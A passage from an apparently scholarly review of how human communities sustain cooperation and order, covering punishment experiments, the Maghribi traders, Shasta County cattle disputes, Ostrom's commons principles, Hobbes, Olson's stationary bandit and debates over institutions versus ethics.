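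In the model of *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), punishers find out how many others will join them before they punish anyone. Groups have 18 members and last 25 rounds on average. At the start, each punisher sends a costly signal that it is willing to punish. If enough others signal too, the punishers cooperate and jointly punish any defector. Otherwise they defect and punish nobody, so a lone punisher loses only the cost of the signal. The total cost of punishing also falls as more punishers take part. If one punisher acting alone would bear a cost of *k*, four would bear *k*/16 each, or a quarter of *k* in total.

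When groups form at random, a population without punishers is still stable, because rare punishers mostly signal without finding enough partners. Slight relatedness within groups changes this result by making punishers more likely to end up together. Boyd and colleagues use a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. At this level, punishers who require one to three partners can spread from very small numbers if cooperation brings the group four times what its members give up, but not if it brings only twice as much. With a threshold of three partners, groups get about two-thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

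Second-order free-riders appear in this model as members who cooperate whenever enough others have signalled that they will punish, but who never punish. They displace the members who neither punish nor cooperate unprompted, but not the punishers. In a group with just enough punishers, any punisher that stopped would end cooperation and lose out itself. The population settles into a mixture of members who punish and members who benefit without punishing. Liars, who signal but don't punish, stay out as long as signalling lowers their payoff enough.

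A group can also have its members pay in advance into a common fund for punishing free-riders, much as taxes pay for police. This is called pool punishment. The fund is a public good too, so a member can keep the original rule but free-ride by not contributing. Karl Sigmund and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that the group can identify such members even when everybody keeps the original rule, because they haven't paid. This avoids the problem that made Axelrod's metanorm fail, which was that agents could catch a non-punisher only after a visible defection. But members have to pay into the fund even when there is nobody to punish.

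The fund also needs enough money to act. In the experiments in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017), cooperation was high only when the fund punished people who had not paid into it before punishing those who had given nothing to the public good.

### What people do in the laboratory

People will pay to punish others. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group. For six rounds the players could punish one another after seeing the contributions, and for another six they could not. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. The groups changed after every round and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if the target behaved better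 later.

Even so, 84% of the participants punished at least once, and they mostly punished people who had contributed less than the average. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over those without it. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of the players contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. In the last round without it, more than half contributed nothing.

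Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. At first about a third chose the group with sanctions. By the end more than 90% had joined it and were contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing. Many of those who moved also began to punish, although they could have left this to others. Guala cites the experiment as evidence that people prefer coordinated punishment, but participants decided individually whom to punish, so it supports peer punishment at least as well.

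People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran much the same game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In Boston, Copenhagen and Melbourne, participants rarely punished anyone who had contributed as much as they had or more. In Athens, Muscat and Riyadh they often did, perhaps partly as revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 out of 20 units in Boston to under 6 in Athens. This antisocial punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. The result supports Boyd and Richerson's warning that punishment can sustain behavior other than cooperation.

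More cooperation does not always leave people richer. In these games, each unit spent on punishment takes three from the target, so four are lost in total. Guala reports that costly punishment often lowers average earnings, and that it fails to raise cooperation significantly when each unit spent takes less than three from the target. Most experiments also protect punishers from retaliation. In the few that allowed it, targets retaliated against about a quarter of the sanctions, the improvement in cooperation vanished, and earnings were among the lowest in any public goods experiment. One experiment by Gächter and colleagues did find that punishment raised earnings, but the same people played together for 50 rounds and seldom had to punish.

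### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

Fehr, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and others use "strong reciprocity" to mean people's willingness to reward cooperation and punish defection at a net loss to themselves. Guala accepts that the experiments measure a real motive, but disputes that such punishment by individuals is what sustains cooperation in everyday life. Laboratory participants may punish because they have no other way to express disapproval, whereas people elsewhere can gossip, complain, leave, or gather allies before confronting anyone.

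Guala finds the evidence from small stateless societies thin, though supporters of strong reciprocity often cite it. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, most of them purely verbal. Punishers suffered bad consequences in 8% of cases, but these included broken friendships and the departure of a group member. Physical confrontation occurred in 2% and never caused serious injury. None of the cases that went badly for the punisher involved food sharing or economic free-riding. Communities that do impose material penalties usually act as a coalition or reimburse whoever does the work, as the Italian villages did by paying their guards a share of the fines.

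Bowles, Boyd and two colleagues replied in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* (2012). They argue that the experiments show people have the relevant motives, and that behaviour in them predicts how the same people cooperate in the field, but that they were never meant as models of how cooperation works. They add that in small societies without formal coercion, disciplining defectors is essential and often costly to the punisher. Sarah Mathew and Boyd had reported the year before that Turkana herders in Kenya beat or fine warriors who desert a raid. In a response to the commentators, Guala held to the narrower claim that nobody has shown *uncoordinated* costly punishment sustaining cooperation outside the laboratory.

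The two sides now nearly agree about coordination, and the 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles is about sharing the cost. But the two sides still disagree about whether punishers lose on balance. Field studies seldom settle this, because a punisher may recover the cost much later, for instance through a reputation that attracts partners. Guala thinks the answer matters little for designing institutions. Even if gossip and ostracism cost something, the advice is still to keep each punisher's cost low or compensate for it, make sure members expect to keep dealing with one another, and let information about their conduct spread.

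## Can order in human communities arise without a ruler?

Gossip and exclusion can keep order in a small group. Several schools in economics, law and political science argue that they can also support markets, farming districts and long-distance trade without a ruler to design or enforce the rules.

### Rules that nobody designed

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic account in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two people rowing a boat keep time without promising each other anything, because neither gets anywhere unless the other rows too. Hume thought property began in a similar way. People leave one another's goods alone as long as others do the same, and the practice strengthens as they experience the trouble that breaking it causes. He believed that languages and money also arose gradually without any promise.

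But a thief gains by stealing, while a rower gains nothing by stopping, so property needs some enforcement. Hume also observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the rest. He thought projects on that scale required government.

In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), the economist Friedrich Hayek contrasted an organisation, which somebody arranges for a purpose, with a spontaneous order, which results from many people following rules without aiming at the overall pattern. He argued that rules spread because the groups that follow them prosper, even if no member can explain why the rules help. His examples include language, markets and the English common law, which judges built up case by case.

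A rule's survival is weak evidence that it is useful, though. As Boyd and Richerson showed, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, and competition between groups may be too slow to remove a bad rule. Hayek accepted that judge-made law sometimes develops badly and needs legislation to correct it. He also thought that in most circumstances a government was indispensable for enforcing the rules, so his theory explains where rules come from better than it explains why people follow them.

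### A judge with no power to coerce

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) describes an enforcement mechanism. It starts with a medieval merchant who sells poor goods at a fair and leaves before the buyer notices. Labels like Kandori's would let strangers refuse to trade with the cheat, but keeping everyone in a large community informed would cost too much.

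Their model makes the problem as hard as possible. No two merchants ever meet twice, and nobody knows anything about a partner's past, so without an institution everybody cheats. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but cannot force anyone to pay. Each trade has the following steps:

1. Each merchant may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
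2. The two merchants trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may appeal to the judge at some cost, but only after paying the fee in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards compensation.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge permanently records any refusal.

Merchants trade honestly only if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. A merchant who skips the fee cannot appeal and can expect to be cheated, so each has a private reason to collect the information that protects everybody. The boycott also avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because merchants expect anyone with an unpaid judgment to cheat them and so lose nothing by refusing to trade honestly with him.

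To see when a cheat will pay voluntarily, take the earlier prisoner's dilemma and subtract 1 from every payoff. Refusing to trade is then worth 0, honest trade 1 and cheating an honest partner 2. Suppose the fee is 0.25 and *d* is 0.9. A merchant in good standing expects future trade to be worth

0.75 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 6.75,

and will pay any judgment smaller than that to keep it. The judgment must also exceed 1, or cheating would be profitable, and it must exceed the cost of an appeal, or victims would not complain. If an appeal costs 2, a judgment of 3 meets all these conditions. With a *d* of 0.5, future trade is worth only 0.75, and a cheat would refuse to pay any judgment large enough to deter cheating.

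The system can work even when costs are much higher. In one of the paper's examples, cheating yields seven times as much as honest trade, the fee is a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if *d* is at least 0.9.

The judge might also be dishonest and, for example, threaten to report a false judgment unless a merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can have good reason to refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect further demands. If the merchant refuses and stays away, the judge gets no bribe and loses a fee. They thought it would be harder to stop a merchant who had really cheated from bribing the judge to hide a judgment.

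The historical evidence fits the model poorly. The model's main inspiration was the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found no private judges there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they were also appointing special wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Towns and religious houses also ran courts, and competition among the courts gave each one a reason to judge impartially. Edwards and Ogilvie also found no sign that the courts followed a separate legal code created by merchants.

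They attribute the fairs' decline to a ruler as well. Philip IV of France, who had acquired Champagne, had Flemish merchants arrested and their goods seized in 1297. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

This means the model loses its best example. Its logic still holds, though, and Milgrom and colleagues had said that the model did not describe any particular place. Part of the mechanism did exist at the fairs, but public officials operated it. When a debtor had left Champagne, the wardens wrote to the authorities where he was staying and asked them to make him pay. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to exclude merchants under that jurisdiction from future fairs.

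### The Maghribi traders

The economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribis, a community of Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. In his view, they relied mainly on reputation. Most of what historians know about them comes from letters and other papers left in a storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo.

A merchant in Cairo could avoid a long journey by having an agent in Sicily sell his goods. But the agent could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference. Greif argued that the Maghribis formed a "coalition" whose members hired only one another as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later became a merchant, agents could cheat him without damaging their own reputations.

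In Greif's model, each merchant joins the boycott out of self-interest. An honest agent expects other members to hire him later, so a modest payment is enough to keep him from risking that income. A known cheat has little future work to lose, so he would need a higher payment to stay honest. Merchants therefore prefer to hire agents with clean records, even if they care nothing about the merchant who was cheated.

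In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) replied that none of Greif's examples showed such a coalition. The Maghribis had access to Jewish and Muslim courts, and their partnerships often had a formal legal basis. In the published version, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts.

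In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. The works cited against him contained only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He thought courts mainly supported reputation, by making misconduct public and helping to define it.

Greif and his critics also disagree about how to read individual letters. A trader named Abūn ben Sadaqa, accused of embezzlement, complained that a former business associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would enter a partnership with him. Edwards and Ogilvie read this as a legal case because the English translation of one letter mentions a "court". Greif points out that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather.

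Greif's reading of the Abūn letters seems stronger, but one ruined reputation does not prove that a whole community enforced a boycott. The number of lawsuits does not settle much either. Edwards and Ogilvie later argued that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to measure how important the courts were. Greif objects that they had earlier relied on the same papers to claim that legal enforcement was widespread. But his case also relies on these papers, which people did not deposit systematically. Also, when the threat of a lawsuit or boycott works, there are few actual cases to record.

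Later work falls between the two positions. In *Making Reputation Work*, Goldberg (2011) concludes that the business community did use its collective power to enforce agreements, but in a rather different way than Greif proposed. In *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, Bernstein (2019) uses more than 200 merchant letters to explain how private enforcement might have worked through the structure of the traders' network.

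### Cattle in Shasta County

In 1982 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed landowners and officials in Shasta County, in northern California, about what happens when cattle stray onto a neighbour's land. In "open range" areas, the cattle's owner is not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land, while in "closed range" areas the owner must pay for any damage. The county had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945, so Ellickson could look for the effects of changing the law.

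Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, found that the law on liability for damage by stray cattle had no effect on how neighbours settled their disputes. Nearly everybody thought that owners should control their animals, whatever the law was. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a rancher and a farmer would reach the same arrangement whether or not the law made the rancher liable. Ellickson concluded instead that the law made no difference because learning and using it cost too much.

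Residents expect one another to put up with minor damage, and they keep rough mental accounts of who owes whom. Neighbours also share fences, water and a volunteer fire department, so they can settle a debt over cattle with a favour of another kind. Larry Brennan, a farmer (Ellickson uses pseudonyms), lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a rancher, Frank Ellis. Brennan refused Ellis's offer to replace it, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

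Neighbours first respond with gossip when an owner lets the account get too far out of balance. If that fails, they may drive the cattle to an inconvenient place or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill cattle, although killing a neighbour's livestock is a crime. Complaints to officials and claims for money are considered more serious steps. In most years nobody in the county sues over trespassing livestock, and an adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher's claim for such damage in 20 years.

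Ellis's case shows where the system fails. His neighbours' gossip did not bother him, so they reported him to the cattlemen's association, but he did not care about his reputation there either. One neighbour, Doug Heinz, eventually held three of Ellis's animals for three months and then sued him for $750, and Ellis countersued. They settled for $300 in damages and $100 in legal fees, which Ellis's insurer paid.

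Residents are also not fully independent of the state. County officials warned owners of straying cattle that the county might close the range if the trouble continued, and ranchers took the threat seriously because closure would weaken their position after collisions with cars. The county thus provided a sanction of last resort, even though its trespass law hardly affected everyday disputes. In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a study of similar conflicts in British settler societies from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, Karsten raises a different objection, that Ellickson's picture of people as rational calculators is flawed.

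### Pastures, forests and irrigation canals

A shared pasture is a social dilemma because the owner of an extra cow gets all the milk but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Many writers concluded that only private ownership or state control could prevent ruin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected counterexamples in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including Swiss pastures, Japanese forests and Spanish irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries. She compared them with failures and proposed eight design principles that characterised the long-lived cases:

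1. The boundaries of the resource and the group of users are clear.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Sanctions start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition.
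6. Users can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments recognise the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

Good rules can make monitoring take almost no extra effort. Where farmers take water in turn, the next farmer has good reason to be at the canal on time and to notice if the current one takes too long. Other communities paid people to monitor. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half the fines.

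Graduated sanctions are harder to explain as deterrence. If compliance depended only on whether *p* × *s* exceeded *g*, a token fine for a first offence would achieve little. Ostrom suggested that many users are willing to keep a rule as long as most others do. Offenders who receive a small fine learn that somebody is watching, and are reassured that others are not getting away with cheating. A heavy fine for one lapse in a bad year might make the offender resentful and less willing to cooperate.

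In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that had tested the principles directly or indirectly and found them well supported. They also split three principles in two. For example, they separated monitoring users from monitoring the resource, since a village may catch everyone who breaks its fishing rules and still not notice that the rules allow too much fishing.

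This support is broad, but it comes mostly from comparing existing communities. A group with a history of trust may find it easier both to organise monitoring and to conserve its forest, in which case the comparisons would overstate the effect of monitoring. The seventh principle also implies that these communities still depend partly on rulers, because a hostile government can destroy local arrangements that work well.

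### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

People who are willing to punish may still disagree about what deserves punishment. Weingast returned to private enforcement with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in *What Is Law?* (2012). They asked whether a legal order could exist if all punishment came from ordinary people acting together.

In their model, a seller deals with two buyers, and a boycott by one buyer is not enough to deter the seller from cheating. Suppose the seller gains 3 by cheating one buyer and loses 2 for each buyer who stops dealing with it. The seller comes out 1 ahead if only the victim boycotts, but 1 behind if both buyers do. The second buyer also loses something by boycotting, so it will do so only if the first is likely to join in and to support it in the same way later.

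The buyers may also judge conduct differently. One may consider late delivery a serious breach, while the other cares only about quality. If each relies on private judgement, one will often boycott when the other doesn't, even when both can see exactly what the seller did. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It needs no power to punish, because its rulings let each buyer predict when the other will boycott. Its role differs from that of the judge in the 1990 model, who tells merchants who has an unpaid judgment.

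Each buyer will join boycotts on the other's behalf only if it expects the shared classification to protect enough of what it cares about. Hadfield and Weingast use this condition to explain familiar features of law. Rules need to be public and stable so that people can predict one another's response. They need to be general so that a buyer can expect protection in future cases. Proceedings need to be open so that buyers can raise circumstances that the existing rules don't account for.

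The model proves that such an order is possible, but it does not explain how people come to accept one classification rather than another. The classification has to satisfy only the people whose participation makes the punishment effective, so if a community can punish without the help of its poorest members, it has no reason in the model to protect them.

### Group size, exit and information

Ostrom's main cases involved between about 50 and 15,000 people, far more than Hume thought neighbours could manage. The larger communities still needed enforcement and developed specialised roles for it, relying on subgroups, paid guards or officials. Exclusion from a bigger community can also be a stronger threat. A merchant excluded from the Champagne fairs, the largest in Europe, lost more than one excluded from a village market. Milgrom and colleagues note that a small rival fair would have attracted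 people who cheated there once and then returned to Champagne.

Exclusion therefore works only when people have a lot to lose by leaving. The Maghribis depended on agents overseas, and established ranching families expected to remain among the same neighbours for generations, but Ellis had lived in the county for only about ten years. Even the Champagne wardens struggled once a debtor was abroad. In one case, the authorities in London put off their demands for seven years.

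Each arrangement also makes it easy to find out who broke the rule. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model reports only whether a judgment is unpaid, a farmer can see whether the water has stopped flowing, and a brand identifies the owner of a stray cow.

Most of these arrangements also deal with people who want to go on trading or farming, and an armed robber may want neither. In 1149, when a French nobleman seized the goods of merchants travelling to the Champagne fairs, the count offered to support the regent of France in any military campaign against the nobleman, rather than rely on a boycott.

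## Does order depend on controlling violence, or on shared beliefs?

A boycott does little to deter someone who takes goods by force. Some theories of social order therefore start with how people bring violence under control. Others start with what people believe, because even a ruler with an army needs soldiers who obey.

### Hobbes's sovereign

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live without a common power over them. He thought people were roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Without a common power, they would fight for gain, for glory and out of distrust. Even someone who only wants to be left alone may attack first, for fear that a neighbour will.

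Suppose two neighbours get 3 each if both keep the peace and 1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 2 and the victim 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. But if A believes that B will attack with probability *q*, A expects an average of 3(1 − *q*) from keeping the peace and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* from attacking. Attacking looks better to A once *q* exceeds 1/2, even if B is in fact just as peaceful as A.

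Hobbes argues that promises do not solve the problem, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. His remedy is for everyone to agree with one another to authorise a sovereign, one person or an assembly, with enough power to punish those who break their agreements. The sovereign can keep the peace partly by lowering *q*. People who expect the law to restrain their neighbours no longer need to strike first, so the threat of punishment also changes the behaviour of those who never wanted to break the rule.

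John Locke objected that people who accept an absolute ruler are like people who protect themselves from polecats by submitting to lions. A sovereign also cannot overpower a nation alone, so something besides his own strength must explain why people obey him. Hobbes recognized this in *Behemoth*, his history of the civil wars, where he wrote that the power of the mighty has no foundation "but in the opinion and belief of the people".

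### A bandit who stays

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained how a ruler could appear without any agreement. A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so villagers have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who can keep rivals out does better by settling down and taking a regular share, in effect a tax. This stationary bandit gains when the villagers prosper, so he has a reason to protect them from other thieves.

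Suppose a village would produce 100 sacks of grain without taxes, and produces one sack less for each percentage point of tax. The bandit gets the most from a tax of 50%, which brings him 25 of the 50 sacks produced. He will also spend grain on guards or a road if each sack he spends adds more than two to the harvest, because he collects half of the increase. He could instead seize all 50 sacks, but then nobody would plant again. If *d* is his chance each year of still being in power the next, steady taxation brings him an expected total of 25/(1 − *d*) sacks, so he will seize the whole harvest if *d* is below 1/2.

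Armed groups have ruled many villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo since the 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. On average, a mine was ten hours' walk from its village. Surveyors spent a week in each village, where they trained local history specialists and interviewed six to eight households in private. They then compared their findings with the specialists' in a day-long meeting.

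The study uses jumps in the world prices of coltan and gold. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 drove the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. Coltan is bulky, and carriers take it out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group can easily tax it at the roadside. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, but a day's mining yields at most about ten grams, which a miner can hide. If bandits settle where they can collect taxes, the two booms should have drawn them to different places.

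The coltan boom led armed groups to take control of the mines, charge customs duties and provide protection. The gold boom led them to settle in the villages where miners' families spent the money from the gold, and to charge miners for permission to work. Doubling the US price of coltan raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations. The process was violent, and in 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points.

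Sánchez de la Sierra also estimated villagers' welfare from their cattle purchases, the number of weddings and the number of people moving in. Compared with villages without a bandit, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, which often collected illegal taxes for themselves. It was no higher under groups that represented foreign ethnic interests. Bandits may choose villages that are already doing well, so he also used a 2003 peace agreement that made several groups withdraw. From these withdrawals, he estimated the benefit of a militia at 0.71 standard deviations and again found no robust benefit from the foreign-linked groups.

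He attributes this to militias and army units caring more about the population. But the militia result comes from regional militias, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 75% for village militias. Protection apparently helped people even when they did not accept the protector's right to rule. All of this evidence relies on villagers' memories, and he left local prices out of his main estimates because villagers' recall of them was too unreliable.

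*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, a later study by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tests Olson's point about the future. It examines a military operation that stopped Congolese rebels from taxing certain villages. The rebels began to plunder the same villagers instead. So a state that takes away a bandit's tax base without disarming him can leave his former subjects worse off.

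### Peace among the powerful

Olson's bandit has no serious rivals in his territory. But in many societies, several leaders have armed followers and none can defeat the rest. North, Wallis and Weingast argue in *Violence and Social Orders* that such leaders keep the peace by sharing out privileges that fighting would destroy.

Suppose two leaders each earn 10 a year, one from a monopoly on salt and the other from the right to tax a port. A war would halve trade, and the winner would take the remaining 10. With even odds, each can expect 5 from fighting and 10 from peace, so the arrangement is self-enforcing. If a reformer then opens the port to everyone, the second leader's income falls to 4 but he keeps his army. He can now expect more from fighting than from peace, so a reform that would make the country richer can start a war.

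North and colleagues call this arrangement a natural state, or limited access order. Only members of the ruling coalition can form organisations, such as trading companies, that the state will support. Keeping others out makes the privileges valuable enough to hold the coalition together, but it also hinders economic and political development. In an open access order, anyone who meets general requirements can start a company or a political party. The government controls the armed forces, and rival organisations compete to control the government. In *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders* (2009), North and colleagues place the shift to open access in the past century or two.

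*The Transition from Limited to Open Access Orders* (2009) describes how this transition happens. Members of the elite first turn their personal privileges into rights that every member of the elite has, regardless of whom he knows. Later they extend these rights to more of the population. England's company law shows the difference between a privilege and a right. Before 1844, people who wanted to form a corporation generally needed a royal charter or a special Act of Parliament. After that, they could register one by following a standard procedure.

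A society is ready for the second step when it meets three "doorstep conditions". *Carolingians at the Doorstep?* (Young 2020) lists these as the rule of law for elites, support for organisations that outlive their members, and centralised control of violence. When courts apply the same law to every member of the elite, a bargain no longer depends on personal ties. An organisation that outlives its founders can make promises that extend beyond their deaths. When control of violence is centralised, a nobleman who loses a lawsuit has no troops of his own to resist the ruling.

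Elites have an obvious interest in securing their own property, but the theory explains less well why they would then share their rights with everybody else. The conditions are also hard to test because, as Young notes, almost all open access societies have been in Western Europe or its offshoots. These societies influenced one another, so they provide few independent cases.

### Norms that people make their own

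The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought self-interest was too changeable to hold a society together, since it can unite two people one day and make them enemies the next. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he pointed out that even a contract depends on rules the parties did not negotiate, such as which promises are binding and what counts as fraud. He believed people obey such rules largely because they share convictions about right and wrong. On this view, punishing a criminal mainly serves to reaffirm those convictions among everyone else, and deterrence is secondary.

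Talcott Parsons used this to answer Hobbes directly in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937). He argued that if people pursue only their own ends by the most efficient means, they will use force and fraud whenever these work. Hobbes needs the same people to take a long view of their common interest and set up a sovereign, which Parsons thought inconsistent. Parsons held instead that people internalise shared values as they grow up, so that they come to want what the norms require and feel guilty when they fall short. If this is right, many people will keep a rule when nobody is watching, and a group will need to punish so rarely that second-order free-riding hardly matters.

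Dennis Wrong, another sociologist, replied in *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961) that this answer left nothing to explain, because people would already want to do what their society expects. Parsons had taken the idea of internalisation partly from Sigmund Freud, for whom it meant inner conflict. Someone who has thoroughly internalised a norm may still break it and feel terrible afterwards. Wrong added that people want wealth, sex and power as well as the approval of others.

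Wrong did not deny that upbringing shapes people. His objection implies that internalised norms are one influence among several, so researchers have to measure how strong they are. This is difficult because people who obey out of conviction usually behave the same way as people who obey out of fear.

### Law as a set of expectations

The economist Kaushik Basu also explains order by beliefs, but he means expectations about what other people will do rather than convictions about what is right. *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) starts from the observation that a new law is only ink on paper. A fine for speeding costs the driver money only if a police officer stops the car and a court collects the fine, though economists usually assume that the law itself changes people's payoffs. In the condition that *p* × *s* must exceed *g*, *p*, the chance of detection, therefore depends on what officials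 choose to do.

Basu therefore treats officials as players in the same game as everyone else. Drivers slow down because they expect the police to stop them. An officer stops speeding drivers because he expects his superior to discipline him if he doesn't, and the superior has similar expectations about others. In another equilibrium of the same game, everybody ignores the speed limit and expects everybody else to ignore it too. Passing a law can move people from one equilibrium to the other by giving them a common idea of what to expect. Hadfield and Weingast's public classification of wrongs does much the same for buyers deciding whether to boycott.

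A law can therefore produce only patterns of behaviour that people could have sustained without it, had they held the right expectations. It will fail if it relies on officials to do something that is against their interests no matter what they expect others to do, which may be why so many laws go unenforced.

In 2011, as chief economic adviser to the Indian government, Basu applied similar reasoning to bribes that officials demand for services people are already entitled to. Indian law punished both sides, so both had reason to keep quiet. He proposed punishing only the official and returning the bribe to the payer, so that officials would expect complaints. But an applicant who will need the same official again next year might still say nothing.

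Basu's theory does not explain why people believe one announcement and ignore another. This may depend on their past experience of the government or their trust in the people who run it. Moral convictions may matter too, in which case his account needs something like Durkheim's.

### Ethics, incentives and economic growth

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thinks economists have neglected such convictions. In *Max U versus Humanomics* (2015), she attacks "neo-institutionalism", the school of economics associated with North, for treating institutions as constraints on people who simply maximise utility. Glukhov cites the essay to support his case against reward maximisation.

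She thinks that what economists call enforcement is often ethics. The rules against bribery are probably the same in Sweden as in India, and the difference lies in what people think of bribes. She also accuses neo-institutionalists of circular reasoning. If "institutions" include every informal norm, then institutions explain behaviour by definition.

One of McCloskey's examples is an attempt to reduce absenteeism among nurses in India by making them use time clocks. The nurses and their bosses conspired to let the absences continue. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson blamed the institutions around the hospitals, while she blames a lack of professional ethics. But the case cannot show that incentives fail without ethics, because the nurses had little incentive to come to work once their bosses excused absences. It fits Basu's account equally well, since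 the nurses could expect their bosses not to enforce the rule.

Her larger argument is that better institutions cannot explain the growth in incomes since 1800, from about $3 a day per person in countries like Britain and Japan to roughly $100. If bad institutions had once kept a country at 20% of its potential income, perfect institutions would raise its income only fivefold, far less than the actual increase. She also points out that Italy and New Zealand had almost the same income per person in 2010, although New Zealand came joint first in a 2012 ranking of honest government and Italy came 72nd. She argues that courts and property rights hardly changed in eighteenth-century Britain, but people came to admire trade and innovation instead of despising them.

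*Institutions and economic history*, a critique of her essay, objects that she never mentions the commitment problem. A ruler strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it, so lenders and investors need a reason to trust him. In 1989 North and Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 gave them that reason by strengthening Parliament against the Crown. The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders had become more confident of repayment.

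Weingast (2016), in *Exposing the neoclassical fallacy*, agrees with McCloskey that ideas of liberty and equality were necessary for modern growth, and that most economists assume them without noticing. But he thinks most attempts to put these ideas into practice fail, and succeed only when institutions give political officials incentives to honour the ideas. Political thinkers from Hobbes to Madison helped devise such institutions in the 150 years before 1800. McCloskey (2017), in *Neo-institutionalism is not yet a scientific success*, replied that British institutions changed little, and that many economies had good property rights from ancient times without growing rich.

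The political scientist Erik Ringmar (2017), in *Comments on McCloskey and Weingast*, sees no real contradiction between the two views. He argues that people pick up ideas in institutions such as universities and newspapers, which also keep the ideas alive and put them to use. He criticises McCloskey for leaving this out and Weingast for reducing institutions to incentives.

McCloskey's arithmetic is a good argument that removing waste cannot alone explain modern growth. It does not show that institutions were unimportant, and she accepts that growth requires reasonably good institutions as well as favourable ideas. If Britain already had the institutions, a change in ideas could have started its growth, but the same ideas might have achieved little in a country where a ruler could seize every new factory. The dispute is also more about wealth than order, and an orderly country can still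 be very poor.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Parts of these theories fit together. North and colleagues include beliefs among the things that let members of an elite deal with one another impersonally. The armed groups in Sánchez de la Sierra's study ran propaganda campaigns in 41% of the episodes in which they ruled a village, so even bandits apparently find it useful for people to accept them. Basu's approach can also fill the gap in Hobbes's theory, since soldiers may obey a sovereign mainly because each expects the others to.

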